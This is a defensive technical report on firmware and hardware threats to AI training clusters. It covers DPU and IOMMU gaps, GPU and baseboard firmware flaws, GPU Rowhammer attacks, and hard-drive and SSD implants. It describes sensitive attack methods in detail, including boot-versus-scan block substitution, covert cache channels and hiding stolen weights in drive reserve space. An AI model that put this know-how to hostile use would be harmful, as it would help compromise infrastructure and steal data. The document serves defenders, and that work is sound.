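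To check whether a card has a fix, the operator has to compare its firmware with the fixed version for its own release line, because NVIDIA maintains several lines in parallel. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* gives four fixed versions for one BlueField authorization flaw, CVE-2025-23256: 35.4554, 39.5050, 43.3608 and 45.1020. A card running a version 41 release probably lacks the fix, even though the lower-numbered 39.5050 has it.

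### When the IOMMU stops a hostile card

If a card with an implant tries to read the server's memory, it sends a PCIe request with an address. The IOMMU looks up that address in a table the operating system maintains for that card, and blocks the request if it finds no matching entry. With the IOMMU on and strictly configured, the card can reach only the buffers the operating system has set aside for it. The same limits apply to other devices that use DMA, such as drives.

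This matters in an AI server because the memory holds the model. Checking a file of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before loading it doesn't protect the copy in memory. A privileged component can change that copy afterwards, according to an Eclypsium report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the research as a joint demonstration with NVIDIA that such a compromise can affect a model's reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it. In the Eclypsium report's example, a small change makes a coding model more likely to pick an unsafe software dependency.

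Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the host is the easiest place to make such changes, but that they could also be made in input and output devices. A network card is a harder starting point, but an attacker there keeps access when the operator reinstalls the host.

There are several situations in which the IOMMU doesn't stop a hostile card.

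The IOMMU can be on without restricting the devices that the host itself uses. In Linux's "passthrough" mode, which administrators often choose for speed, those devices can reach all of the host's memory. An inventory script that records only "IOMMU enabled" will not detect this setting.

A card starts running its own code before the host's operating system loads. In DPU mode, the host's network driver can't load until the card's driver has finished loading. If UEFI doesn't turn on the IOMMU, the card can alter the operating system in memory while the operating system loads. The IOMMU's protection can also lapse when UEFI hands over control to the operating system.

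In December 2025 the CERT Coordination Center warned that the UEFI firmware on some desktop motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI reported that DMA protection was on but had failed to set up the IOMMU during early start-up. An attacker with a malicious PCIe device in the machine could read or change memory before the operating system's defenses existed. The flaw gives access during each start but doesn't itself change any flash. Researchers at the games company Riot Games found it, since people also use DMA cards to cheat at games. The flaw shows that a status line in the UEFI menu is poor evidence that DMA protection works, though the notice doesn't show that AI servers have the same fault. An operator can ask the server maker for test results, or test one server with a device that attempts DMA during start-up.

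**The IOMMU does not protect memory that the card is allowed to access.** With RDMA, the operating system deliberately gives the card access to large areas of memory, which in a training job may contain the data an attacker wants to steal or alter. The IOMMU also works in blocks of at least 4 KB, so a small packet buffer may share a block with unrelated data. Linux often waits some milliseconds before withdrawing access to a buffer it has finished with, because doing so immediately slows the network. *Thunderclap* (Markettos et al., 2019) describes a device that imitated an ordinary network card and used weaknesses of this sort to attack several operating systems that had the IOMMU on.

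**Transfers to and from GPU memory often bypass the IOMMU.** AI servers commonly let network cards read and write GPU memory directly, through a PCIe switch. PCIe has a feature that sends these transfers through the IOMMU for checking, but operators often turn it off because it slows training. A compromised ConnectX card may then be able to reach GPU memory that the server's IOMMU table doesn't cover. In a cluster that holds valuable weights, this is probably the largest gap.

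**A card can learn about a program's data without reading it.** *NICraft* (2025), presented at the European research conference ESORICS, describes how malicious card firmware can observe programs through the main processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the programs share. In the method, called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache, waits, and then measures whether another program has displaced the contents. The paper reports that the firmware could steer this attack through the operating system's ordinary code for reassembling packets that arrive in pieces. The IOMMU would be unlikely to block the attack, because the card only delivers packets.

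The researchers used the technique to build a hidden channel between a program and the card that firewalls don't see. It carried 0.1 bits per second upstream and 0.76 downstream. At those speeds, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes between about 6 and 43 minutes, while sending a gigabyte of model weights would take centuries. They also detected periods of typing by 20 users with over 96% precision. *NICraft* assumes the malicious firmware is already on the card and gives no new way to install it. In an isolated cluster, the channel could let a program with no network access pass a secret to the card, but the card would still need somewhere to send it.

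### What each BlueField mode lets the host write

A BlueField's operating mode determines whether someone with root on the server can put an implant on the card. NVIDIA's *Initial Configuration* describes three modes.

| Mode | Arm processor | What root on the host can write to the card | Ways to change between NIC and DPU mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Inactive | Network firmware, the Arm side's start-up firmware and software, and the mode setting | Host, card's UEFI menu, card's BMC, server's BMC |
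| DPU | Runs Linux and controls the host's traffic | The same, until the operator locks the host out | The same, plus the card's Linux system |
| Zero Trust | Runs Linux and controls the host's traffic | None of these, if every restriction is on | Return to DPU mode first, from the card's Linux system |

The host installs software on the card's Arm side through RShim, a channel that accepts complete software images and gives access to the card's console. Cards ship configured to trust the host. NVIDIA's *DPU Mode Installation* lists disabling the host's RShim access as a separate step that the operator must perform after updating the card. If the operator skips it, an attacker who briefly has root on a server can try to install software on its DPUs, with only the cards' signature checks to prevent it.

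Operators who don't need a DPU often choose NIC mode, which keeps the Arm processor off so that malware in its Linux system doesn't run. But NIC mode leaves the host with write access to the card, and NVIDIA doesn't support combining it with Zero Trust. An attacker with root on the host could use the host's tools to switch the card back to DPU mode, and the Arm processor would start at the next reset. The operator should therefore block the host from changing modes on any card that stays in NIC mode.

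Zero Trust mode is DPU mode with restrictions on the host. It can block the host from flashing firmware, using RShim, taking ownership of a port, and reading certain counters and traces. The operator sets these restrictions individually, so a card in Zero Trust mode may still have some of them off. The host can't turn the mode on or off, but the card's own Linux system can, and no setting prevents that. Anyone who gets root on the card can therefore lift the restrictions on the host.

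The server's BMC is another weak point. It can switch a card between DPU and NIC mode through NC-SI, the sideband link between a BMC and a network chip, and the operator can't lock this route. NVIDIA doesn't support switching directly from Zero Trust to NIC mode and warns that combining the two may lead to undefined behavior. This makes it hard to rely on the DPU to contain a compromised server, since that server's BMC could send a command with an undefined result.

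Two other settings need attention. Every BlueField ships with the same published password on its UEFI menu. The card also has its own IOMMU, which Arm calls an SMMU, to limit what devices can reach in the card's memory. Owners can turn it on or off, but NVIDIA warns that it can slow some network traffic, so it needs testing under a real training load.

### The DPU as a guard

NVIDIA sells the DPU partly as a security device, and the case for it is serious. Software on a host can't reliably enforce security rules once an attacker controls that host. A DPU sits outside the host's operating system and handles its packets, so it can enforce network rules that root on the host can't remove. *SADRA* (2026) argues for this approach because the check runs on every remote request and the host can't tamper with it. Amazon's cloud uses its Nitro cards in a similar way.

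Both properties hold only if the card is not compromised. *SADRA* states the second for a model in which the host is untrusted, and an implant in the DPU reverses that model. The attacker would then control both the firewall and the place from which the operator expects to watch for attacks. A compromised DPU is worse than no DPU, because the operator will tend to believe its reports.

Using the DPU to monitor the host creates another conflict. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) shows how to deploy BlueField-3 cards in Zero Trust mode with Argus, a service that looks for attacks on the host by examining its memory. The card needs broad access to host memory to do this, and a strict IOMMU would block that access. The operator therefore has to choose between monitoring the host from the card and using the IOMMU to protect the host from a compromised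 card.

Whether a network card or a DPU is better depends on where the attacker is likely to start. A DPU in Zero Trust mode helps against tampered software or a malicious insider on the host, because it limits what a compromised server can send to others. If the main worry is an implant that arrived with the hardware, the DPU mainly adds places where one could hide. That is usually the bigger worry for a cluster with no outside connection and servers of uncertain history.

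An operator in that position should buy servers without DPUs where the design allows it, and enforce network rules on the switches. If the servers come with DPUs, the safest approach is to rewrite all of each card's storage before first use, starting with its BMC. The card should then run in Zero Trust mode with every restriction on, the host's IOMMU set to strict, and memory monitoring off. ConnectX cards offer fewer choices because they have no general-purpose system to harden or inspect. A B300 has eight of them next to its GPUs, so the most useful step is to find out whether the server can check their transfers to GPU memory and to measure how much that slows training.

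## Judging GPU and GPU baseboard firmware

A GPU must hold a model's weights unencrypted while it computes with them, so an implant in GPU firmware would be closer to the weights than one anywhere else in the server. But it would be unusually hard to write, because NVIDIA's recent GPUs check their firmware with code that is permanent in the chip. The baseboard around the GPUs has weaker points, and the most serious published flaws are in the HMC, the controller that manages the baseboard.

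### Flash on the board and files from the driver

A GPU is run by several small processors, separate from the cores that do the arithmetic. On NVIDIA's current chips, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks other firmware, the GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up the chip and manages its resources, and SEC2 handles encryption and other security work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 by IBM and Ohio State University, describes all three as microcontrollers of the open RISC-V design.

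Some of the code for these processors comes from the video BIOS (VBIOS), the GPU's start-up firmware, which is stored in flash on the board. In the 2020 Ampere generation, the VBIOS includes a signed program that verifies and starts other processors inside the GPU after a reset, before the server's driver has loaded, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't change the VBIOS.

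The GSP's main firmware, by contrast, comes as files with NVIDIA's Linux driver, whose installer puts them on the server's disk (NVIDIA, *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*). The driver loads these files onto the GPU at each start, so a reinstall replaces them with whatever copy is in the new system image. Altered GSP firmware could survive a reinstall only with help from elsewhere, such as a UEFI implant that changed the files again, and the GPU would still have to accept the altered firmware.

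The GPU also stores settings in an area called InfoROM. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that each setting has an active value and a persistent one, which the GPU applies at later starts. The settings include error correction, confidential computing and the configuration of NVLink, the connection between GPUs. If someone changed a persistent value before a reinstall, the change would still apply afterwards, and comparing firmware versions wouldn't reveal it. The eight stores of GPU settings in the B300's readout are probably InfoROM areas.

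| Firmware | Where it is | After a reinstall | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSP's first code | Permanent in the chip | Unchanged, and nobody can rewrite it | Nothing, because the other checks start from it |
| VBIOS and the FSP's updatable firmware | Flash on the board | Survives | The FSP's permanent code, and an external root of trust where there is one |
| InfoROM settings | Storage on the GPU's board | Survive | Not published |
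| GSP firmware | Files on the server's disk | Replaced | The FSP checks the first part, which checks the rest |
| HMC | Flash on the baseboard | Survives | Probably an external root of trust |
| NVLink switches | Usually flash on the baseboard | Survives | Probably an external root of trust |
| FPGA and PCIe switches | Usually flash | Survives | Not published in detail |

The baseboard parts have their own version numbers, which the operator has to track separately. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists seven for the GPU tray: the VBIOS, NVLink switches, external roots of trust, HMC, FPGA, PCIe switch and retimers (chips that refresh PCIe signals as they cross the board). NVIDIA estimates that updating the whole tray takes about 11 minutes.

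The NVLink switches deserve close attention because they carry the data that GPUs exchange during training. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, this traffic is unencrypted even in confidential computing mode, according to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Blackwell GPUs such as the B300 can encrypt it in that mode.

NVIDIA's manual lists the size of each firmware file for the switch trays in a 72-GPU rack. The BMC's package is 65 MB and the root of trust's is 225 KB, so the BMC has almost 300 times as much firmware to review.

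### How the signature checks fit together

On Ampere, the chain began with permanent code in one of the GPU's small processors. It checked the signature on a highly privileged program, and that program then checked and started less privileged code on the other processors, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* sets out. Hopper and Blackwell use a shorter chain:

1. The external root of trust, a separate microcontroller on the board, starts before the GPU. It reads the flash and checks the FSP's firmware.
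2. The FSP's permanent code checks the same firmware again.
3. The driver tells the FSP where to find the first part of the GSP firmware, and supplies its hash, signature and public key. The FSP checks this part and starts it.
4. That first part checks the rest of the GSP firmware and starts it.

The first two steps come from an NVIDIA engineer's answers in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*. The engineer also said that the external chip controls updates to the flash, so the old GPU firmware doesn't install its own replacement unsupervised.

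The GPUs in a B300 probably rely on the FSP alone, without an external root of trust. The engineer's description of the chain includes the external chip only "if present". The readout lists seven external roots of trust, two of them on the motherboard. The other five are too few for each of the eight GPUs to have its own, and the HMC and the switches probably need some of them. An operator should ask NVIDIA which chip controls writes to the GPUs' flash.

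In the third step, the public key arrives with the code it is meant to verify, as it did in Supermicro's failures. The check works only if the FSP compares the key with something it already holds. The kernel documentation doesn't describe this comparison, but the FSP almost certainly makes it, because Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

Signatures also don't rule out a rollback. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns operators using NVIDIA's confidential computing features that going back from baseboard firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That doesn't establish whether the hardware refuses the older version, and the warning doesn't cover servers running in the ordinary mode.

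In the ordinary mode, an attacker with root on the host has little need for a GPU implant to read weights. Gu and colleagues point out that host administrators in this mode can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. An implant would mainly let the attacker keep that access after a reinstall.

Confidential mode closes most of this route, but it requires running each job in an encrypted virtual machine on a main processor that supports it. Gu's team read the H100's entire 16 MB register space in both modes. About 8% of the reads returned data in ordinary mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode, where 1,042 locations remained readable. The team asked NVIDIA what those locations do.

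### From the BMC to the HMC to the GPU

NVIDIA has disclosed three flaws directly relevant to the GPU tray. To exploit any of them, an attacker must already be an administrator or tenant, so an outsider can't use them to break in over the network.

| Flaw | Component | Where the attacker starts | Design error | Published effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | HMC on Hopper eight-GPU baseboards | Administrator on the BMC | Debug access set at the wrong level | Administrator on the HMC, with code execution and data tampering | 8.1 |
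| CVE-2025-23337 | HMC on GB200, GB300 and B300 | Administrator on the BMC | The same | The same | 6.7 |
| CVE-2024-0141 | VBIOS on Hopper eight-GPU baseboards | Tenant with use of a GPU | A control interface with too little access checking | Denial of service | 6.8 |

OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) put both HMC flaws in the same class of error. Chips and boards have debug interfaces for manufacturing and repair, which give different users different levels of access. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) quotes the definition of the error: the maker "assigns the wrong debug access level to an internal asset". NVIDIA hasn't published which interface was involved.

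The second flaw became public in September 2025, six months after the first, and affects the next generation of hardware. It has a lower score only because NVIDIA rated the first flaw as crossing from one security domain into another and the second as staying within one. For an operator, the second flaw is just as serious, because both have the same precondition and result.

In an isolated cluster, an attacker with root on the host could become a BMC administrator through an open command channel, then use either HMC flaw to become an HMC administrator. The HMC handles firmware for the tray. On Lenovo's GB300 compute tray, updating the HMC automatically updates the firmware of the main processors and GPUs too.

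The GPU's own signature check should stop an attacker who controls the HMC from loading modified firmware onto the GPU. The attacker could still hold back updates, offer the GPUs older signed firmware, or report false versions and temperatures to the BMC. The HMC is therefore a more plausible place for an implant than the GPUs it manages. The published effects include running code on the HMC but don't mention a lasting change to its flash, which would probably also require getting past the HMC's root of trust. Code held only in the HMC's memory would be lost when it restarted.

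Even after the flaw is fixed, the BMC still delivers the tray's update packages, and a compromised BMC could discard them as iLOBleed did. NVIDIA's update order for a GB200 rack puts the BMC's package first and the HMC's second, with a full standby power cycle after each. The same order is right for cleaning a tray of unknown history.

Firmware 1.6.0 fixes both 2024 flaws on Hopper baseboards, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025). The file names of the affected releases run from HGX-22.10-1-rc57 to HGX-22.10-1-rc67, and the July 2026 release is HGX-22.10-1-rc83, so only the last number shows whether a tray has the fix. The newer flaw affects GB200 1.2, GB300 0.8 (a development release), and B300 0.6. An operator with an early B300 should compare its HMC release with NVIDIA's bulletin before relying on it.

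The VBIOS flaw, described in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025), lets a tenant write to an unsupported location and put the GPU into a bad state. Of the three flaws, only this one is in the GPU's own stored firmware, but its published effect is an outage, and nothing in the record suggests that the attacker can change the VBIOS. The flaw still conflicts with one of NVIDIA's stated aims. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the company works with cloud providers so that a malicious customer can't leave a GPU unusable for the next customer.

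Attackers aren't known to have used any of the three flaws. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reported no attacks when the first two became public, and CISA listed no exploitation of the third when it assessed the flaw two days after disclosure.

### Taking over a server without changing its firmware

Two attacks published in 2026 can take control of a server from its GPU without changing any of its firmware. They rely on Rowhammer, a physical weakness in memory chips. Memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a row of cells. If a program activates one row repeatedly and fast enough, charge leaks from the neighboring rows and some of their bits flip. Access rules don't prevent this, because the program activates only rows it is allowed to use.

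*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the first of these attacks on an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card. The GPU keeps its page tables, which record what memory each program may use, in the same memory as the programs' data. An ordinary program gained access to all of the GPU's memory by flipping the right bit in its own page table. The University of Toronto team used this access to copy cryptographic keys and language-model weights. They also changed a single branch in a mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of machine learning models from as much as 80% to zero.

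They then had the GPU use DMA to corrupt data that its driver trusts. The driver runs with high privilege on the main processors, so this gave them root on the host. The IOMMU was on but didn't stop the attack, because it permits the GPU to write to that data.

The attack required the ability to run a program on the GPU, a card with GDDR6 memory, and error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. The team found two cloud providers renting out such cards with ECC off by default. Turning it on can reduce speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by 6%.

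*GPUThor* (2026), from the same university, works without that condition. It varies the pattern of memory accesses so that the chip's built-in protection tracks decoy rows, and causes so many flips that ECC can't repair them. CyberInsider (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as in the first GPU Rowhammer attack. In August 2026, OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, relayed NVIDIA's guidance on the attack. The cards confirmed to be affected are the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, and updating the driver doesn't fully fix the problem.

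NVIDIA's guidance also states that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is hard to reconcile with *GPUBreach*, where the attack reached the host with the IOMMU on. A strict configuration narrows what the GPU can write, but the driver still has to share some memory with the GPU, and the attack went through that memory. The IOMMU is worth turning on but shouldn't be the only defense.

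The GPUs in a B300 use a different type of memory, HBM, and nobody has yet published a Rowhammer attack on HBM in a GPU. *GPUHammer*, the 2025 paper that came before both of these attacks, reported no bit flips on an A100 with HBM, but that result covers only one GPU model and one family of access patterns. ECC also stopped every published GPU attack until *GPUThor*, and Lin's team notes that NVIDIA's security notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

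Flipped bits disappear when the memory loses power or a program rewrites it, so neither attack is an implant, and comparing flash chips with reference images would not detect either. The risk to firmware comes afterwards, because root on the host gives an attacker a path to the BMC and from there to the HMC. In an isolated cluster, this matters most if some people are allowed to submit training jobs but not to administer the servers.

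The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. NVIDIA recommends watching for memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and row remapping, in which the GPU swaps a failing row for a spare one. An operator who keeps those logs on a separate machine has some chance of noticing an attempt. Because the InfoROM stores the ECC setting, an attacker who turned ECC off before a reinstall may have left it off for the next user. An acceptance check should therefore include that setting on every GPU.

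### Why the lack of a known implant proves little

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a lasting implant in the firmware of a data-center GPU. Triulzi's hidden login from 2008 ran partly on a graphics card, but that was long before NVIDIA had its current firmware checks.

The absence of reported GPU firmware implants is some evidence that they are rare. Planting one in a Hopper or Blackwell GPU's flash would require a flaw in a firmware check that starts from permanent code, a debug route around that check, or NVIDIA's signing key. Criminals who can use an unpatched BMC instead have little reason to try.

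It counts for much less against a state, partly because few outsiders can examine the code. NVIDIA has published much of its Linux driver, but the firmware inside the GPU remains closed, and some of it is encrypted, so even a perfect copy of the flash chip's contents may be unreadable. Gu and colleagues had to work out what each processor does by intercepting the driver's messages and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. According to the patents, SEC2 sets up confidential mode, but NVIDIA staff said in a talk that the FSP does. The accounts of Blackwell conflict too. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP, but Gu's team found code in NVIDIA's driver that can start it through SEC2.

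Researchers who can't determine which processor starts another would have trouble noticing an implant in either. Their experiments also examined data moving between the main processors and the GPU, where they found leaks in unencrypted message headers. They did not test attempts to alter firmware. BMC firmware is a useful comparison because Supermicro's signature check also had no published bypass until researchers analyzed it closely.

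An attacker with the signing key, or with access to firmware before NVIDIA signs it, could produce an implant that passes every check in the chain, including a signed report of the GPU's measurements. An operator can't rule this out by inspecting the server, but can clean the BMC and HMC and then install the same current release on every GPU. An implant would then have to be in NVIDIA's own release or survive a supervised rewrite.

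### AMD accelerators and Google's TPUs

NVIDIA's flaws and protections don't apply to other makers' accelerators. AMD's Instinct GPUs have a broadly similar split between start-up firmware, stored in flash on the module, and further signed files that AMD's open-source Linux driver can load. The source of each processor's code varies between models. An operator should ask AMD where each processor's code comes from, which component checks each image, and how the server's BMC reaches the modules' own management controller.

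Google designs its TPUs, and most customers rent them in Google's data centers. Renters can't choose the firmware or read the flash, so they have to trust Google to clean the hardware between customers, as SoftLayer's tenants had to trust IBM. Anyone who takes delivery of TPUs should ask Google for the same details that a buyer of AMD's GPUs should request from AMD, and get the answers in writing before the cluster is sealed, because only Google will be able to supply replacement firmware.

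## Judging storage controllers, from hard drives to NVMe SSDs

Drives are a more established target than GPUs. The NSA had an implant for hard-drive firmware by about 2008. Reimaging a server depends on its drives storing and returning exactly what the installer writes.

### How a drive works as a computer

A hard drive stores data on spinning magnetic disks, and a solid-state drive (SSD) stores it in flash memory chips. Both have a controller, a chip with its own processors and firmware that handles every request from the server.

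In *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor* (2013), Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues worked out how an ordinary hard drive starts. A small program built permanently into the controller loads a second program from a flash chip on the drive's circuit board. The second program loads the main firmware from a reserved area of the magnetic disks that the server can't address. An implant could be in the flash chip or on the disks, so swapping the circuit board might not remove it.

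SSDs start in a similar way, but they usually keep the main firmware in the same flash chips as the owner's data. Many also have a small SPI flash chip for the serial number, error logs and sometimes the start-up code, as Meijer and van Gastel found in *Self-encrypting deception*, a study of SSDs made between 2014 and 2018.

A controller can write flash memory in small pages but erase it only in much larger blocks, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. When the server changes data, the controller therefore writes the new version to a fresh page and updates a translation table that links the server's logical addresses to physical pages. The old version stays in the flash until the controller erases its block.

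This method needs spare space. Srinivasan's 2025 survey of ways to hide data in SSDs, *Security and Forensics*, puts an SSD's reserve at 7% to 28% of its flash. On a drive with 4 TB of flash, that is 280 GB to 1.1 TB that the operating system can't list or read.

The drives in AI servers use NVMe, a standard for drives that connect over PCIe, and they can't work without DMA. To write a file, the operating system puts the data and a request in the server's memory and signals the drive. The drive's controller fetches both by DMA, stores the data and writes a completion notice back into memory. Older SATA drives can't reach memory like this, because the hardware that performs DMA is on the server's side of the cable.

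### One version at boot, another in a scan

The operating system requests a block by its logical address, and the firmware determines which physical data to return. The usual protocols don't require cryptographic proof that this is the data last written to that address. Firmware with an implant can therefore keep two versions of a block and choose which one to return on each read.

A server reads its boot loader, operating system kernel and then file-system records in much the same order at every start. A security scan reads blocks in a different order, usually long after power-on. An implant in the drive's controller can use these differences to return altered code to the boot process and the original code to the scan.

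In 2014 the security researcher Nicholas Weaver pointed out a weakness in this trick. If an examiner removes the drive and switches it on in another machine, the drive can't distinguish that from a normal cold start, so the examiner may get the altered block. A more careful implant could avoid this by waiting for the reads of a real boot, which form a recognizable pattern, according to *Pandora's Box in Your SSD* (Wertenbroek and Dassatti, 2024).

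The same trick could defeat an integrity check on model weights. If an operator hashes a large weights file and then starts a job that reads the file again, the drive could return the genuine file for the check and an altered one for the job. It is safer to load the weights into memory, hash that copy and use it without rereading the drive. Nobody has published a drive implant that targets weights, and such an implant would have to recognize the file, but the precaution takes little effort.

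### The NSA catalog and the Equation group

The earliest public record of a drive implant is an entry in a leaked catalog from the NSA's hacking unit. *IRATEMONK* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the entry and dates it to 2008. The implant, also called IRATEMONK, targeted hard drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung in desktop and laptop computers. When the computer started, the drive substituted its own version of the master boot record, the first block that older PCs ran from a disk. NSA staff could install the implant remotely or by intercepting a shipment. It also worked with a file system common on Linux, but not on machines with RAID hardware, which combines several drives.

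The entry lists the status as "Released / Deployed" but not the number of targets. IRATEMONK wouldn't work unchanged on a current AI server, because UEFI doesn't run the master boot record. An attacker would have to substitute the boot loader instead.

In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a group of attackers it called the Equation group. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) covers two software modules, apparently built in 2010 and 2013, that could rewrite drive firmware and store data in hidden sectors. According to the company's research blog, Securelist (2015), the modules affected over a dozen drive brands. The full report instead lists drive categories, six for the older module and twelve for the newer one, which also covers some SSDs from makers such as Micron and OCZ.

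Kaspersky recovered the modules that installed the altered firmware, but its researcher Vitaly Kamluk told Threatpost that it didn't have the firmware itself. He said the attackers hadn't needed to exploit a coding error, because the drives' update mechanism was open to anyone who understood it. They did need detailed knowledge of each maker's firmware, and Kamluk suspected that they had obtained internal manuals.

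In *Drive Firmware Security*, trulycrisp later independently analyzed the 2010 module, the only one with a public sample. The module carries out single low-level operations on a drive, while the attackers' server supplies most of the logic. It also manages a private storage system in the drive's reserved area. One part of that storage probably held code to substitute for the master boot record, and another, of up to about 33 MB, was probably for hidden data.

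The 2010 module covers the same four makers as IRATEMONK and seems to use the same boot method. This suggests that the two may be the same tool, but doesn't prove it.

Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the Equation group and found the firmware module on only a few. It concluded that the group kept the module for its most valuable targets or for unusual circumstances. The true number could be higher, because security software on the host is unlikely to detect this kind of implant. Costin Raiu, another Kaspersky researcher, explained in a comment on the Securelist post that drives have a standard command for writing firmware but none for reading it back. He added that rewriting the firmware hadn't always helped, because updates left some areas untouched and one drive rejected an update as "already the latest version".

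The group also had a worm called Fanny, which didn't alter drive firmware. According to Kaspersky, it created a hidden storage area on USB sticks. On a computer with no internet connection, it saved information about the system there and ran any commands the attackers had left. When someone later plugged the stick into an infected computer that was online, Fanny sent the information out. Using the same USB sticks repeatedly to bring updates into an isolated cluster gives such a worm a way to carry commands in and data out.

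### A backdoor in an ordinary hard drive

Kaspersky never saw the implant in operation, but an academic team, Zaddach and colleagues, had already put a backdoor in the firmware of an off-the-shelf SATA hard drive. They used only public information and reverse engineering to build it, and they installed it with the manufacturer's own update tool, which requires administrator rights on the host.

The researchers' code ran between the drive's cache and the part of the firmware that writes to the disks. It searched the data for a secret marker and, when it found one, replaced the block before the drive stored it. The drive had already reported the write to the server as complete by then, which hid most of the delay this added.

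The team measured write speeds over 30 runs, bypassing the operating system's cache to make any slowdown as visible as possible. The altered drive wrote 37.57 MB per second and the unaltered one 37.91, a difference of under 1%. Changing the cable affected the speed more than that, so an operator can't expect to find a drive implant by benchmarking.

An attacker could use such a drive to steal data from a web server without any other access to it. The attacker posts a comment on a forum that the server hosts, and includes the marker and a block number in the text. The drive replaces the stored comment with the contents of that block, which the attacker reads by viewing the comment. The altered firmware was unstable when it read several blocks in a row, so the team tested this only on an emulated drive. In that test, the attack retrieved the server's password file in about 40 seconds and copied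 data at roughly 74 KB per second.

An outsider can't post the comment in an isolated cluster, so another use the team proposed is more relevant. The firmware could watch for an installer writing the operating system's login program and store a version with a backdoor instead, so that the reinstall itself would put the malware on the server. Reading the file back would reveal the change, because the drive has stored the altered version. For detection, the team suggested that operating systems occasionally reread recently written blocks and compare them with the copy still in memory.

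### How well SSDs check their firmware

Signed firmware should stop this kind of attack. Meijer and van Gastel found protections against unsigned code on all the SSDs they studied, but bypassed them on several models. The drives came from Crucial, Samsung and SanDisk, whose parent companies accounted for roughly 60% of the market.

| Drive | Design error | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | A diagnostic command could change any part of the controller's memory | Software on the host |
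| Crucial MX300 | The controller ran start-up code from an SPI flash chip without checking it | An opened drive |
| SanDisk X600 | The controller's permanent start-up code had a flaw that allowed altered code to run | An opened drive |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | The debug port was left working | An opened drive |

The two older Crucial drives are the worst case, because malware on the host could infect the drive and then survive a reinstall. The SanDisk flaw extends beyond the drive an attacker can access, because every X600 contained the same secret key, which was used both to sign and to check updates. Someone who extracted the key from one drive could sign firmware that every other X600 would accept. An ordinary public-key signature avoids this problem because the drive holds only the public key, which can't be used to sign firmware.

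The research focused mainly on the encryption built into these drives. On several models the data key didn't depend on the owner's password, so anyone who took over the controller could unlock the data without the password. The makers confirmed the problems and released or began developing fixes. In 2019 Seagate said in a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosures of security flaws, that its self-encrypting drives, including the NVMe ones, weren't affected.

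These were consumer drives, the newest from 2017, but the results still show what to ask about a current drive.

### Hiding data in the spare space

A drive's reserved space can hold data as well as an implant. *Forensic Issues and Techniques to Improve Security in SSD with Flex Capacity* (Ahn and Lee, 2021) describes an attack on SSDs whose owners can change the size of the reserve. The attacker saves malware as an ordinary file, deletes it, and enlarges the reserve to take in the flash where the deleted data remains. On a server with two such drives, the attacker can shrink the other drive's reserve so that the total capacity looks unchanged. Returning the first drive's reserve to its original size brings the malware back.

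Shrinking the reserve can also expose old data, because drives often don't erase an area when they return it to normal use. Ahn and Lee proposed a simulation but reported no measurements. The attack also needs control over the drive's capacity settings, and the hidden file does nothing until another program retrieves and runs it.

Srinivasan's survey lists ways for altered firmware to hide data without changing the visible settings. The firmware can keep some flash out of the translation table, or report good blocks as worn out and use them privately. The survey also covers timing channels, in which one program makes the drive slower or faster and another reads the delays as a message. It includes no experiments and gives no speeds for these methods.

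In an isolated cluster, the most worrying use of a drive's hidden reserve space is probably to steal model weights. An implant could copy the weights there over several months, and they would leave the cluster, despite its network isolation, when the drive failed and someone returned it to the manufacturer. Wiping the drive through its own firmware wouldn't necessarily remove the copy.

### What a malicious NVMe drive did in tests

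Wertenbroek and Dassatti built a malicious NVMe drive to find out how much damage one could do. They used a single-board computer that cost under $200, had an eight-core Arm processor and ran Linux. They wrote firmware that made it look and work like a normal SSD, and connected an ordinary SSD behind it to store the data. Linux and Windows hosts accepted it without a special driver.

The table gives the main attacks they carried out and their assessment of each defense. It also includes one point they didn't discuss, which is that secure boot on most Linux distributions doesn't check the file that holds the boot settings.

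| Attack | Result | IOMMU | Secure boot | Encryption by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger hidden in ordinary data | The drive activated when the server stored a web cookie containing a preset key | No effect | No effect | Almost always prevents it |
| Altered start-up program | Root on Linux | No effect | No effect, because it doesn't check that program | Prevents it |
| Direct access to the server's memory | Full control of Linux in 42 seconds and of Windows in 11 | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
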